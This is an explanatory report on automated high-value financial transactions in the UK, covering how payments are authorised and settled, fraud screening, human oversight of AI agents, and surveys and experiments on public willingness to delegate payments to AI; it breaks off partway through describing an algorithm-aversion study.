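# Public acceptance and human oversight of automated high-value financial transactions

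## How a large payment is made and where people approve it

Automated financial transactions are payments, trades and loans in which software does some or all of the work that clerks, brokers and loan officers once did. The software checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, sends the instruction to the right place and moves the money. People begin to disagree about this automation when a transaction is high-value, meaning large enough that an error would seriously harm the person or firm involved. No single legal threshold defines high-value. Human oversight means the ways people keep control of the software, whether they approve its actions beforehand or watch it run and step in when something looks wrong.

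The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps, such as choosing a product and paying for it, with little human input. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The review also reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them.

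A payment has three stages. Someone asks for it (initiation), someone with the right to do so approves it (authorisation), and the money moves between banks (settlement). Two British payments, one small and one large, show where people are involved.

### A £40 card purchase

A shopper pays £40 by holding a card to the terminal at a till. This both initiates and authorises the payment, because the shopper is entitled to spend from the account and has accepted the amount on the screen. The terminal sends a request over a card network, such as Visa's, to the bank that issued the card. Software at the bank checks that the card is valid, that nobody has reported it stolen, that the account holds £40 and that the purchase does not look like fraud. The bank's answer comes back in a second or two, and no employee reads the request. The card industry also calls this automatic answer an "authorisation",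 but here the word means approval by someone entitled to give it.

When a shopper pays with a Visa card, money moves between the banks only after the purchase. Visa adds up what the banks owe one another over a 24-hour cycle, and each bank then pays or receives a single net sum through its account at the central bank (Bank of England, 2018). Banks settle weekend purchases on the next business day.

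The shopper can still get the £40 back through a new payment in the opposite direction, which leaves that net sum unchanged. The shop can give a refund. If it doesn't, the shopper's bank can in some cases claim the money from the shop's bank under the card network's rules. This is called a chargeback. If a thief used the card, the purchase was an unauthorised transaction (one made without the customer's actual or legally implied authority), and the bank usually bears most of the loss.

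### A £400,000 transfer for a house

In a house purchase, the buyer's solicitor might gather £400,000, part savings and part mortgage, and must pay it to the seller's solicitor before the buyer gets the keys. Solicitors commonly make this payment through CHAPS, the UK's same-day system for large or urgent payments. According to *CHAPS*, a guide by the Bank of England, which operates the system, payments have no minimum or maximum amount, and customers must submit them by 5.40pm.

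Size alone does not determine which of the two systems a payment uses. Faster Payments, the system behind ordinary online transfers, has had a limit of £1 million since February 2022, up from £250,000, according to the *Annual Summary of Payment Statistics 2025* (2026). The systems differ in how the banks settle with each other afterwards.

In a typical firm, a cashier enters the amount and the account details of the seller's solicitor, and a partner then checks the entry and authorises the payment. RBS's *CHAPS conditions* list several reasons why a payment may not go through on time, including an illegible instruction, too little money in the account, and a signature that does not follow the account's signing rules. A check called Confirmation of Payee compares the name the cashier typed with the name on the receiving account. HSBC Innovation Banking presents it to clients as a protection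 against fraud and misdirected payments. The bank's fraud software may also flag the transfer, in which case an employee may telephone the firm before releasing it.

All of those human approvals come before the bank sends its settlement instruction. Software handles the steps after that. The instruction travels over SWIFT, the network banks use for such messages, to the Bank of England, where a computer system moves £400,000 from the sending bank's account to the receiving bank's.

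The payment is now final. The rulebook, the Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* (2025), refers to "irrevocable finality at the point of settlement", and HSBC tells customers much the same. This finality appeals to the seller's solicitor, who can safely release the keys. But if a cashier typed the wrong account number, the firm cannot reverse the payment. It can only ask the receiving bank for help and ask the recipient to return the money.

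### Settlement is already automatic

The Bank of England's system uses real-time gross settlement (RTGS). "Gross" means it settles each payment individually and in full, and "real-time" means it does so throughout the day instead of adding payments up to settle later.

Suppose customers of Bank A send £10 million to customers of Bank B, and £9 million goes the other way. Under net settlement, which is used for cards, only the difference of £1 million moves, at the end of the cycle. This requires little cash, but until then each bank depends on the other staying solvent. Under gross settlement, both sums move in full and neither bank is left waiting for money from the other, but Bank A needs far more cash to hand. The Bank of England's *A brief introduction to RTGS and CHAPS* (2019) describes this trade-off and concludes that gross settlement is best for high-value payments, where one bank's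 failure could do the most damage to the others. Faster Payments falls between the two methods. The payee gets the money almost at once, while the banks settle net later and set cash aside in advance to cover what they might owe.

In the second quarter of 2026, CHAPS settled 215,118 payments a day, worth £411.6 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes*. Over a 12-hour day, that is about five payments a second, averaging £1.9 million each, which is too many for any official to read or approve. Securities trades and the net sums from cards and other retail systems brought the daily total to £902 billion. If a bank marks a CHAPS payment as urgent, it settles immediately, provided the money is there. Other payments wait about eight minutes on average while software looks for payments between banks that it can settle simultaneously, so that each bank needs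 less cash.

People monitor the system and step in when it breaks. One afternoon in July 2024, an expired security certificate disrupted CHAPS for 91 minutes. The Bank kept the system open for about an extra hour, and every payment that banks had submitted went through. Staff dealt with the technical fault and did not reconsider whether any particular firm should pay another.

More of this stage may become automatic. *CHAPS times extended as Bank of England work toward 24/7 settlement* (Today's Conveyancer) describes a planned "earmark and release" process, in which the system would lock the funds and the asset being bought. Releasing the lock would then start both transfers.

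Settlement software already moves enormous sums without a person approving each payment. This causes little controversy, probably because the software doesn't choose the payee or the amount. Someone has set both before the instruction arrives. The dispute is about whether software may also handle the two earlier stages, deciding that a payment should be made and giving the approval that used to come from a person.

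### What a human approval consists of

The cashier and the partner in the house purchase were following a maker-checker control, a rule that one person enters a transaction and another must approve it. This guards against mistakes and employee fraud because a second person checks each transaction. It works less well when both people rely on the same faulty information. If a criminal sends the firm a forged letter with new account details, and the partner checks the cashier's entry against that letter, the details will match and the check won't reveal the fraud.

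A maker-checker control is an old form of what writers on AI call a human in the loop, in which a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial authorities, discussed both in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft suggested a human in the loop where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Its example of a human on the loop was a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts an employee when a customer grows frustrated.

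In that example, an employee can apologise for a bad answer and correct it. Watching protects a customer only if there is time to act before a mistake becomes permanent. There is plenty of time with the £40 purchase, but there may be none with an urgent CHAPS payment, and the person on the loop would only see that £400,000 had gone. A kill switch, which stops an automated system at once, has the same limitation because it can prevent the next payment but can't reverse one already made.

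This looks like a strong argument for keeping a person in the loop whenever a payment is large and final, provided that the person actually checks it. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. According to Mills, human review weakens when reviewers have too much work, have too little information, or rely too readily on the software. The FSB draft advised firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent proposes, a practice it called rubber-stamping.

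A reviewer's approval rate is hard to interpret. If software makes one error in every thousand proposals, a careful reviewer approves 999 of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 1,000. The two look nearly identical on the firm's records until someone discovers the bad payment. To tell them apart sooner, the firm could insert deliberate errors and see who catches them.

### Three levels of autonomy

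What a person still has to approve depends on how much the software does. Mills sets out five roles for the human, from "operator", who uses AI as a tool, to "observer", who monitors a system that acts continuously. For payments, three levels are enough, and the house purchase can illustrate each.

At the lowest level of automation, software reads the file, works out that £400,000 is due on Friday and recommends a CHAPS payment. The cashier decides whether to follow the recommendation and, if so, enters the payment by hand. The partner approves it as before.

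At the next level, software acts after permission. It prepares the whole payment, but nothing leaves the account until the partner presses a button. The software has replaced the cashier as maker, so only one person now looks at the payment instead of two, and that person is the one exposed to automation bias. A firm that wants two people to look must require two approvals. The FSB draft listed human approval or dual authorisation, for transactions above a certain value, among the possible controls on AI agents that handle customers' money. In the final text of October 2026, the FSB asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

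At the highest level, software acts within preset rules. The firm might allow it to pay any completion sum up to £500,000 to any solicitor on a verified list, once both sides have signed the contract. The partners approved this class of payments, perhaps months earlier, without knowing which ones would fall into it, and nobody approves the Friday payment individually. When a customer sets such limits for an AI agent, the limits form a mandate. Standing orders have worked this way for decades, but each repeats one payment to one payee, while an agent may choose among payees and amounts. Mills sees the deeper risks around consent, accountability and redress at this level, because the person sets the boundaries and looks at the results afterwards.

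### Size, reversibility and refunds

Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high-value or material to the customer. But "high-value" has no fixed meaning, even within CHAPS, a system built for high-value payments. In the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics* published in late 2025, the average CHAPS payment was £1.7 million but the median was £4,668, because a few very large transfers between financial institutions pull the average up. The £400,000 for the house is about a millionth of what CHAPS settles in a day, but to the buyer it may be all their savings and a debt that lasts 25 years. Someone with £50 left until payday could reasonably call the £40 purchase high-value.

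An approval threshold in pounds has to suit the customer, and even a well-chosen one applies only to single payments. Software that may pay up to £5,000 without a person's approval can still lose £400,000 in 80 payments unless there is also a limit on the total.

Nor does size settle whether a payment is reversible. CHAPS has no minimum, so £40 sent that way is as final as £400,000.

The buyer's right to a refund depends largely on who authorised the payment. If a thief breaks into the buyer's online banking and sends £400,000 by CHAPS, the transfer is final between the banks, but the buyer's own bank will usually have to reimburse most of the loss because the buyer didn't authorise the payment. If the buyer instead sends the same sum to the thief after receiving an email that appears to come from the solicitor, with new account details, the buyer has authorised the payment. Under rules that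 took effect in October 2024, victims of such scams can claim reimbursement for consumer CHAPS payments, but only up to £85,000. The buyer would lose the other £315,000 unless the bank chose to pay more or someone recovered the money. The regulator had first settled on a maximum of £415,000, which would have covered the whole payment.

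## Fraud screening and routine payments, where automation is widely accepted

British banks must repay most unauthorised transactions, so they have a strong reason to stop them before the money leaves. They rely mainly on software that checks card payments and transfers as they arrive and refuses some without asking anyone. Banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Criminals stole the other £703 million. Few customers object to this software, though it handles far more of their payments than any AI agent does.

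### From payment to score

Suppose someone uses the card from the £40 purchase to order a £900 laptop online at three in the morning. The payment request gives the bank the amount, the time and the type of shop. The bank's software adds what the bank already knows, such as how much the customer usually spends, how many payments have been made with the card in the past hour, and whether the customer has bought from this shop before.

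Fraud screening also uses data from outside the bank. In 2025 UK Finance sent about 2.8 million stolen card numbers to the banks that issued them, and mobile networks now send banks live signals that can point to a scam. For payments made in an app, some banks also measure how the person types and swipes, because a thief with the right password may handle the phone differently from its owner.

A statistical model turns all this into one score. Engineers build the model from past payments that the bank now knows were genuine or fraudulent, and a new payment scores highly if it resembles the fraudulent ones. The calculation takes a fraction of a second.

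The bank's staff decide in advance what should happen at each range of scores, and the software applies those rules. On a scale from 0 to 999, a bank might let a payment scoring below 700 pass without the customer ever learning of the check. From 700 it might ask the customer for a one-time passcode, from 850 hold the payment until the customer or an employee confirms it, and from 950 refuse it outright. If the laptop purchase scores 780, the buyer has to enter a passcode. Although the bank can hold a transfer, it can't hold a card purchase because the shop needs an answer within seconds. It has to decline the purchase, text the customer and let them try again.

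The passcode involves a person in the process again, but UK Finance says criminals commonly get past this check by talking customers into reading out the codes. Even so, the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to passcodes and similar checks.

### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments.

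| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 alerts, about 15%, are fraud. The software correctly clears 99.5% of genuine payments, but these outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1, so the 0.5% it wrongly flags produce more alerts than the fraud does. These numbers are invented, and the 90% detection rate is probably generous. The industry's figure of 70p in the pound measures the value of payments rather than their number, and it includes fraud stopped by every other control.

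A customer who makes 400 payments a year would have two genuine ones flagged, on average. A text message usually resolves the problem within a minute. Having a card declined at a petrol station after filling the tank is much worse, as is having the money for a house held until after the 5.40pm deadline. The industry's headline figures cover money stolen and money saved, but not the genuine payments that banks stopped by mistake.

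For the bank, the difficulty is staff time. If an employee spent five minutes on each alert, 5,895 alerts would take 491 hours, or about 65 working days. This is a good reason to send most alerts to the customer's phone and keep employees for the largest or strangest payments. Reviewers who have just cleared five false alarms may also clear the sixth alert without looking, and so miss a fraud. This is the opposite of automation bias, because they are trusting the software too little.

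The bank can cut false alarms by raising its threshold. Suppose the software then wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments instead of 0.5%, but catches 70% of the fraud instead of 90%. Alerts fall to 1,699, of which 41% are fraud. The bank stops 3,996 fewer genuine payments and misses 200 more frauds. At £158 each, those frauds cost £31,600, or about £8 for every false alarm avoided, which a bank might well accept to avoid annoying a customer. If each fraud were a £400,000 house payment, the cost would be about £20,000 per false alarm avoided. It therefore makes sense to accept many more false alarms on large transfers and to pay people to investigate them.

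People also catch some frauds that automated scoring is likely to miss. Under the Banking Protocol scheme, branch staff learn to spot customers who may be dealing with a criminal, and they call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering came back to their branch about another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van, where police arrested them. A payment like this looks normal to fraud software in many respects because the real customer is using their own card and PIN. According to UK Finance, the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call.

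Losses from scams in which the customer authorises the payment rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%.

### What people say they accept

Americans are much more willing to trust AI to monitor their money than to move it. In YouGov's *Trust in AI banking* (2025), 56% said they would trust AI to flag unusual transactions and 51% to compare financial products. Only 29% would trust it to handle customer enquiries, 16% to move money with approval, and 10% to make financial decisions automatically. The article's heading dates the poll to 2025, but the article gives no interview dates or sample size, so small differences between these numbers deserve little weight.

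The 40-point gap between flagging a transaction and moving money with approval is surprising, because approval is the safeguard that banks and regulators most often propose. Here it seems to add very little, since the figure for moving money with approval is only six points higher than for automatic decisions. The article doesn't specify who would give approval, and some respondents may have pictured a bank employee instead of themselves.

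Generation Z, the youngest adults in the poll, trusted AI in finance more than any other generation did, at 29%. Yet only 44% of them trusted it to flag unusual transactions, compared with 64% of baby boomers, so general enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain why people like fraud alerts. Perhaps older customers have received more of these alerts, or have more money to protect.

The British pattern is similar. YouGov surveyed 2,158 adults on 10 October 2025 and found that fraud detection, identity protection and round-the-clock customer service were the most widely accepted uses of AI in finance. Only 19% were comfortable with financial advice from AI, and 60% were uncomfortable.

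TD (2026), a Canadian bank that also operates in the United States, commissioned a survey of 2,504 Americans from an online panel between 18 and 25 February 2026. Of those surveyed, 67% were comfortable with AI in fraud detection, and 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations independently. TD's summary also describes the 18% as people who would let AI make important financial decisions, which is different because a recommendation does not move money.

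The share of Americans who use AI to help manage their finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year, but the 18% figure hardly changed. Comfort with automated savings goals held steady at 61%, according to TD's announcement of the results (2026). So people used AI much more without becoming much more willing to hand over decisions.

For the Canadian edition of the survey, TD (2026) had the polling company Ipsos interview 2,501 adults between 17 and 23 February. Of these, 59% were comfortable with banks using AI as long as there was "meaningful human oversight", a condition few people would object to. When asked what companies could do to increase trust, 55% chose taking responsibility for errors and 52% chose human oversight. The difference is too small to mean much, but the similar figures suggest that people value accountability for errors about as much as human oversight.

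### Automatic payments in everyday life

People who tell pollsters they wouldn't let AI move their money often have a dozen direct debits. The customer gives a company permission once, and the company then collects what it is owed. It can change the amount and the date if it gives notice, and there is usually no upper limit. The British Direct Debit Guarantee entitles the customer to an immediate and full refund from the bank if the company or the bank makes an error.

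Variable recurring payments, a newer arrangement, let the customer cap each payment and the total over a period, much like a mandate for an AI agent. Open Banking (2026), which sets Britain's standards for connecting apps to bank accounts, reports less fraud on these payments than on single instant payments. The caps may not fully explain the difference, since many variable recurring payments only move money between a customer's own accounts.

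At a cash machine, software makes much the same checks as for a card purchase and releases the notes without a clerk. Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, leave more decisions to software. They ask customers about their goals and how much loss they could stand, choose a set of funds to match, and then buy and sell to keep the mix steady. Customers don't approve each trade, and they bear the loss if the market falls. But these customers chose the service, so their comfort with it is weak evidence of how other people would feel.

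### How much banks let AI decide

Most UK financial firms use AI, but few give AI agents broad autonomy. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 86% of 196 firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Among the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Most agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Fewer than 10% of firms used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

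Another survey seems to contradict this, probably because it defines autonomy differently. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. An agent that looks up a customer's file without asking has some autonomy, but not broad autonomy.

Ordinary fraud scoring, which neither survey's figures for agents cover, is much older than agents and already makes final decisions about individual payments. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that, of 352 financial firms that volunteered answers between October 2025 and January 2026, 57% were using or piloting AI for fraud detection. The share may be this low for such an established use because more than a third of the firms were very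 small, some were asset managers or insurers with few payments to screen, and banks can also screen payments with fixed rules that involve no AI.

Controls on banks' AI have not kept up with its use. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders that FT Longitude ran for SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. All but one said their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, but 42% lacked defined kill switches for models that cross preset limits. If a fraud model at one of those banks began refusing thousands of genuine payments, staff would have to work out how to stop it while customers waited to pay. Of those surveyed, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031.

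### Four possible reasons for acceptance

People might accept automation because it protects them, the sums are small, errors can be undone, or someone will refund them. None of these reasons applies to all the services described above.

| | Protects the customer | Small sums | Errors can be undone | Refund guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | Yes | Not always | Often | For most fraud it misses, but not for the trouble of a false alarm |
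| Mortgage direct debit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cash machine | No | Yes | Rarely | For most thefts |
| Automated investing | No | Not always | No | Not for market losses |

Flagging fraud, comparing financial products and calculating credit scores are all uses of AI that don't move money. Protection is an obvious reason to welcome fraud alerts, but it doesn't explain support for the other two uses as well. Almost as many Americans trust AI to compare financial products as to flag fraud, though comparisons give them little protection. In TD's American survey, 66% were comfortable with AI calculating credit scores, which mainly protect the lender. The polls also asked about flagging or detecting fraud, not about refusing payments. Some people who approve of alerts might feel differently if they were among the 4,995 whose genuine payments triggered one.

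It is even harder to explain people's acceptance of automated payments by saying the sums are small. If the house buyer borrowed £300,000 of the £400,000 over 25 years at 5%, the lender would collect about £1,754 a month by direct debit. Over the whole loan that is roughly £526,000, in 300 payments that nobody approves individually. A pension fund's software pays retired people in much the same way for decades, and for some of them it is most of their income. These payments are large but predictable. If the lender took £17,540 one month, the borrower would notice and phone to complain that morning. People also don't seem to mind when the bank's fraud software checks the £400,000 payment.

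After a fraud, the customer's balance is often restored because the bank or the shop takes the loss, without the theft itself being undone. A thief who empties an account at a cash machine keeps the cash, and the laptop from a fraudulent order may never come back. The ability to undo errors is therefore a weaker explanation for public acceptance than it first appears.

The refund is therefore the more convincing explanation. Banks refund almost all cases of card fraud, according to UK Finance, and the Canadians' wish for companies to take responsibility for errors suggests that refunds matter to people. Refunds have also spread to payments that customers authorised themselves. In the first year of the reimbursement rules for scams, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered. None of these polls included a question about whether people would let AI move their money if the bank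 promised to repay every mistake, so they can't show how much of the resistance a guarantee would remove, and some people use automated investing without one.

The customer's earlier choice may matter as much as the refund. With a card payment, a direct debit or a cash machine, the customer has already decided who should get the money, and the software can only carry out that decision or block it. A robo-adviser comes closer to making the decision for the customer. Only 19% of people in the British poll are comfortable with financial advice from AI, the poll's nearest equivalent to a robo-adviser.

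## The FCA's 2026 survey and the experiments on trust

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) can show how support for a single service changes as software takes over more of it. The polls on fraud alerts and financial advice can't, because they compared one task with another. To provide evidence for the Mills Review, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 people in April 2026. All of them had a current or savings account, as almost every adult in the UK does. Yonder recruited them from an online panel and set quotas so that they resembled the population in age, gender, region and other respects.

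Yonder randomly assigned each person one of five services to judge: moving money between accounts, switching financial products, managing insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing. About 1,000 people considered each service, and everyone read its three versions in the same order. The versions match the three levels of autonomy in the house purchase: the AI only makes suggestions, acts with the customer's permission each time, or acts within preset rules and notifies the customer afterwards.

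### Reluctance begins before any money moves

Across all five services, 36% of people would definitely or probably use the version that makes suggestions, 30% the version that asks permission, and 20% the version that acts within preset rules. The share who would definitely not use the service rose from 26% for the first version to 41% for the last. Only 7% would definitely use even the version that makes suggestions.

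| Would definitely or probably use it | Suggests only | Acts with permission | Acts within preset rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

Moving money is the least accepted use of AI at every level of automation, even the level at which AI only monitors the customer's accounts and warns that there may not be enough to pay a bill. Only 24% would use AI in this way, the same share that would let it renew or switch their insurance without asking.

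Support fell by eight points at the third level, the smallest drop of the five in both points and proportion. If people mainly feared that software would send their money to the wrong place, support should have started high and fallen sharply at that level. The transfers were mostly between the customer's own accounts, for example to avoid an overdraft, although the third version also mentioned paying bills. A customer could reverse most mistakes of this kind in a minute.

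People may be more reluctant to give AI access to their accounts than to let it transfer money. Only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% would not. Acceptance also falls roughly as the software needs to see more. Insurance services need to read policies, borrowing and investing services need data on income and spending, and services that move money need to monitor bank accounts. But the benefits also differ. Comparing insurance policies is a chore that can save real money, while a warning about a bill adds little for someone who already checks a banking app.

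The survey also found that asking permission each time raised support by five points for moving money, close to the six-point difference in YouGov's American poll, and by 15 points for insurance. Perhaps people think there is more to decide when changing insurer than when transferring money to cover an overdraft.

People expected their own approval to catch errors. For the version that only makes suggestions, those who expected fewer mistakes outnumbered those who expected more by 20 percentage points. That lead shrank to six points for the version that acts with permission, and for the autonomous version, those who expected more mistakes led by 13 points. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that the software itself became less accurate. Even for the version that only makes suggestions, more people expected scams and fraud to get worse than to improve, and the gap widened with each level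 of autonomy.

The fixed order makes the fall from 36% to 20% less reliable. Someone who has just considered a cautious product may rate the bolder one lower by contrast, or may repeat the first answer to stay consistent, so the true fall could be larger or smaller. The gap between insurance and moving money is firmer evidence, because different people judged the two services and Yonder assigned them at random. All the answers are predictions about products that most people have never used. No description mentioned a sum, so the survey can't show whether the same person would delegate £40 but refuse to delegate £400,000.

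### Protection, and who believes they have it

In the survey, 67% of respondents were highly concerned that AI in financial services would leave them unprotected if something went wrong, 68% that their data would be misused, 62% that it would make costly mistakes, and 59% that they would lose control of their money. The ranking of these worries means little, because Yonder supplied the list and respondents gave high scores to almost everything on it.

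Yonder asked people what would make them more likely to use AI for their finances and let them pick up to three answers. Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong came first, at 32%, followed by a proven record of accuracy, at 30%, and an easy way to opt out or speak to a human, at 22%. Another 24% said that nothing on the list would persuade them. Among the rest, about 42% chose protection. This supports the idea that refunds account for much of the public's comfort with cards and direct debits, but it also suggests that a guarantee would not win over everyone, because some people don't want the service at all.

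Most respondents didn't know what protection they have now. Yonder asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT went wrong. There is no formal route, because the company has no duty to consider the complaint fairly and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, can't take it. Only 40% knew this, 39% had no idea, and 21% believed in at least one route that doesn't exist. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% believed in such a route. This is an accountability gap, where an automated system causes a loss and no party is clearly obliged to explain it or pay for it. The question was only about advice, though, and a customer whose bank sends an unauthorised payment has much stronger rights.

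People who have used AI were more willing at every level (48%, 40% and 28%). Willingness may grow as AI becomes more familiar, as the FCA material suggests, but people who are comfortable with AI are also more likely to try it, and they tend to be younger. Among 25- to 34-year-olds, 30% would use the autonomous version, compared with 7% of those aged 75 and over. TD's American figures cast doubt on the FCA's suggestion, since use grew much faster than willingness to delegate.

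The people most willing to use autonomous AI for their finances may also be the most likely to overestimate their rights. Yonder divided people who use AI at least monthly by whether they trusted it not to mislead them and to make clear when it didn't know something. Of the trusting group, 51% were likely to use autonomous AI for their finances and 39% thought they could complain if its advice went wrong, compared with 21% and 18% of the sceptical group. A bank that launched an autonomous service now would probably attract many customers who overestimate their rights.

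Financially vulnerable people were also more willing than average to use the autonomous version, at 28%. An error of £50 can be serious for someone with little to fall back on, but these customers may also gain more than most from software that prevents a missed bill. However, only 14% of people in households with incomes below £15,000 would use the autonomous version, so the survey doesn't show a simple link between being short of money and being willing to delegate.

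### Why other surveys give different answers

Several other surveys asked about letting AI pay or trade, and the companies behind them generally have an interest in the result. Visa is building payment tools for AI agents. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, by its chief product officer (Forestell, 2026), reports a poll of 2,065 Americans that Harris conducted for Visa in May 2026. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* summarises research it sells to clients. Deloitte, which advises banks, surveyed almost 2,600 American bank customers.

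Two surveys found more enthusiasm. Plaid, whose software connects apps to bank accounts, surveyed Americans about managing money with AI, and Grant (2026) reports the results in *Consumers Are Putting More Financial Decisions in AI’s Hands*. *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* draws on research by its publisher, PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry.

| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
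|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | US bank customers | An agent acting on their finances without their approval | 83% would feel anxious |
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | An agent completing a purchase and paying, even with limits set in advance | About 75% uncomfortable |
| Visa, reported by Forestell | US adults | Generative AI handling payments | 23% would trust it |
| Visa, reported by Forestell | US adults | The same, with Visa securing the payment | 61% would trust it |
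| Plaid, reported by Grant | US consumers | An agent executing trades by itself | 44% would trust it |
| PYMNTS | US consumers interested in using AI | Delegating both routine and large purchases | 49% would do it |

Deloitte's 83% is the hardest figure to interpret, because an agent that acts "without their approval" could be working within limits the customer agreed to or ignoring them. Even a customer who was happy to set up a mandate would be anxious about an agent that ignored its limits. Forrester removed this ambiguity by mentioning the limits, and its result is close to the 68% of British people who would not use the FCA's autonomous version. The few people in Forrester's survey who accepted some autonomous payment mainly had in mind routine purchases, cheap items or strict preset rules. This suggests that the size of the payment matters, but the evidence comes from a small minority,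 and Forrester's public summary gives no sample size.

PYMNTS's 49% figure excludes people who weren't interested in AI. PYMNTS also reports that nearly 70% of American adults are open to using an AI assistant for at least one routine task. If the 49% refers to that group, it amounts to about a third of all adults. Among people who use AI in a shop's app or website, 58% would rather complete the purchase themselves.

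Plaid's 44% is harder to reconcile with the 20% of British people who would let AI save and invest for them within preset rules. Plaid would benefit from wider use of such services, and investors may be more comfortable with automated trading than other people. Most respondents also expected companies to reimburse customers for AI's errors, so some may have trusted the agent because they assumed someone else would pay for its mistakes.

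The jump from 23% to 61% when Visa secures the payment favours Visa's business. The question introduced a familiar brand and a promise of security together, so the result can't show which of them persuaded people. Other surveys also find more trust in established payment firms. According to PYMNTS, just over a quarter of shoppers open to generative AI would most trust an autonomous assistant from their digital wallet provider, nearly a fifth would most trust one from a card issuer, and 16% would most trust one from a shop. Forrester found low trust whichever company supplied the agent. People may care more about who guarantees the payment than about who builds the agent.

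### Do higher stakes make people refuse?

None of these surveys varied what people stood to lose. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 143 students in Germany that came close to doing so. Each student imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should carry out its service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Three of the services could do serious harm if they failed: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

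For every service, a student earned €4 if it succeeded and nothing extra if it failed. A card draw decided the outcome, with odds that matched the success rate of the student's choice. Choosing the experts therefore always cost 40 cents on average. In the three less serious cases, 71% of students chose the algorithm, but only 51% did in the three serious ones. Students who chose the experts showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. They were more likely to give up accuracy when the consequences were serious. If the MRI scans had been real, the doctors would have misread 40 in every 100 and the software 30.

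The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about money. The students' own stake was the same in every story, and the stories differed in more than seriousness. Computers have forecast the weather for decades, while few people have seen one assess a criminal case. Each service also had only 22 to 25 students. Earlier evidence was mixed. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, whose work Filiz and colleagues discuss, described errors with larger and smaller consequences, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan. They found that the size of the consequences made no difference, but their participants earned nothing for choosing well.

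In *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, Bizer and Filiz (2024) found that when a decision carried a risk of loss, people became less willing to use an algorithm that demonstrably beat a human expert. Payments carry this risk. A customer who lets software pay a bill saves a few minutes but may lose the whole sum if it pays the wrong person.

Refusing to delegate a large payment can also be sensible. Suppose software saves the customer time worth £1 on each payment, but sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and nobody refunds the loss. On a £40 payment the expected loss is less than half a penny, so the software is worth using. On a £400,000 payment the expected loss is £40, to save the same £1 of time. A customer who would almost never make that mistake should enter the large payment by hand. But if the customer would make it once in 5,000 payments, entering it by hand has an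 expected loss of £80, and refusing the software is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Surveys can't separate the two cases, because they don't include a question about how often people think they make mistakes themselves.

A direct test would have people delegate real payments of different sizes and separately vary whether they approve each payment and whether someone refunds the errors. Serious consequences probably increase resistance, but without such a test we can't say by how much for a given sum.

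### After the software makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the right answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

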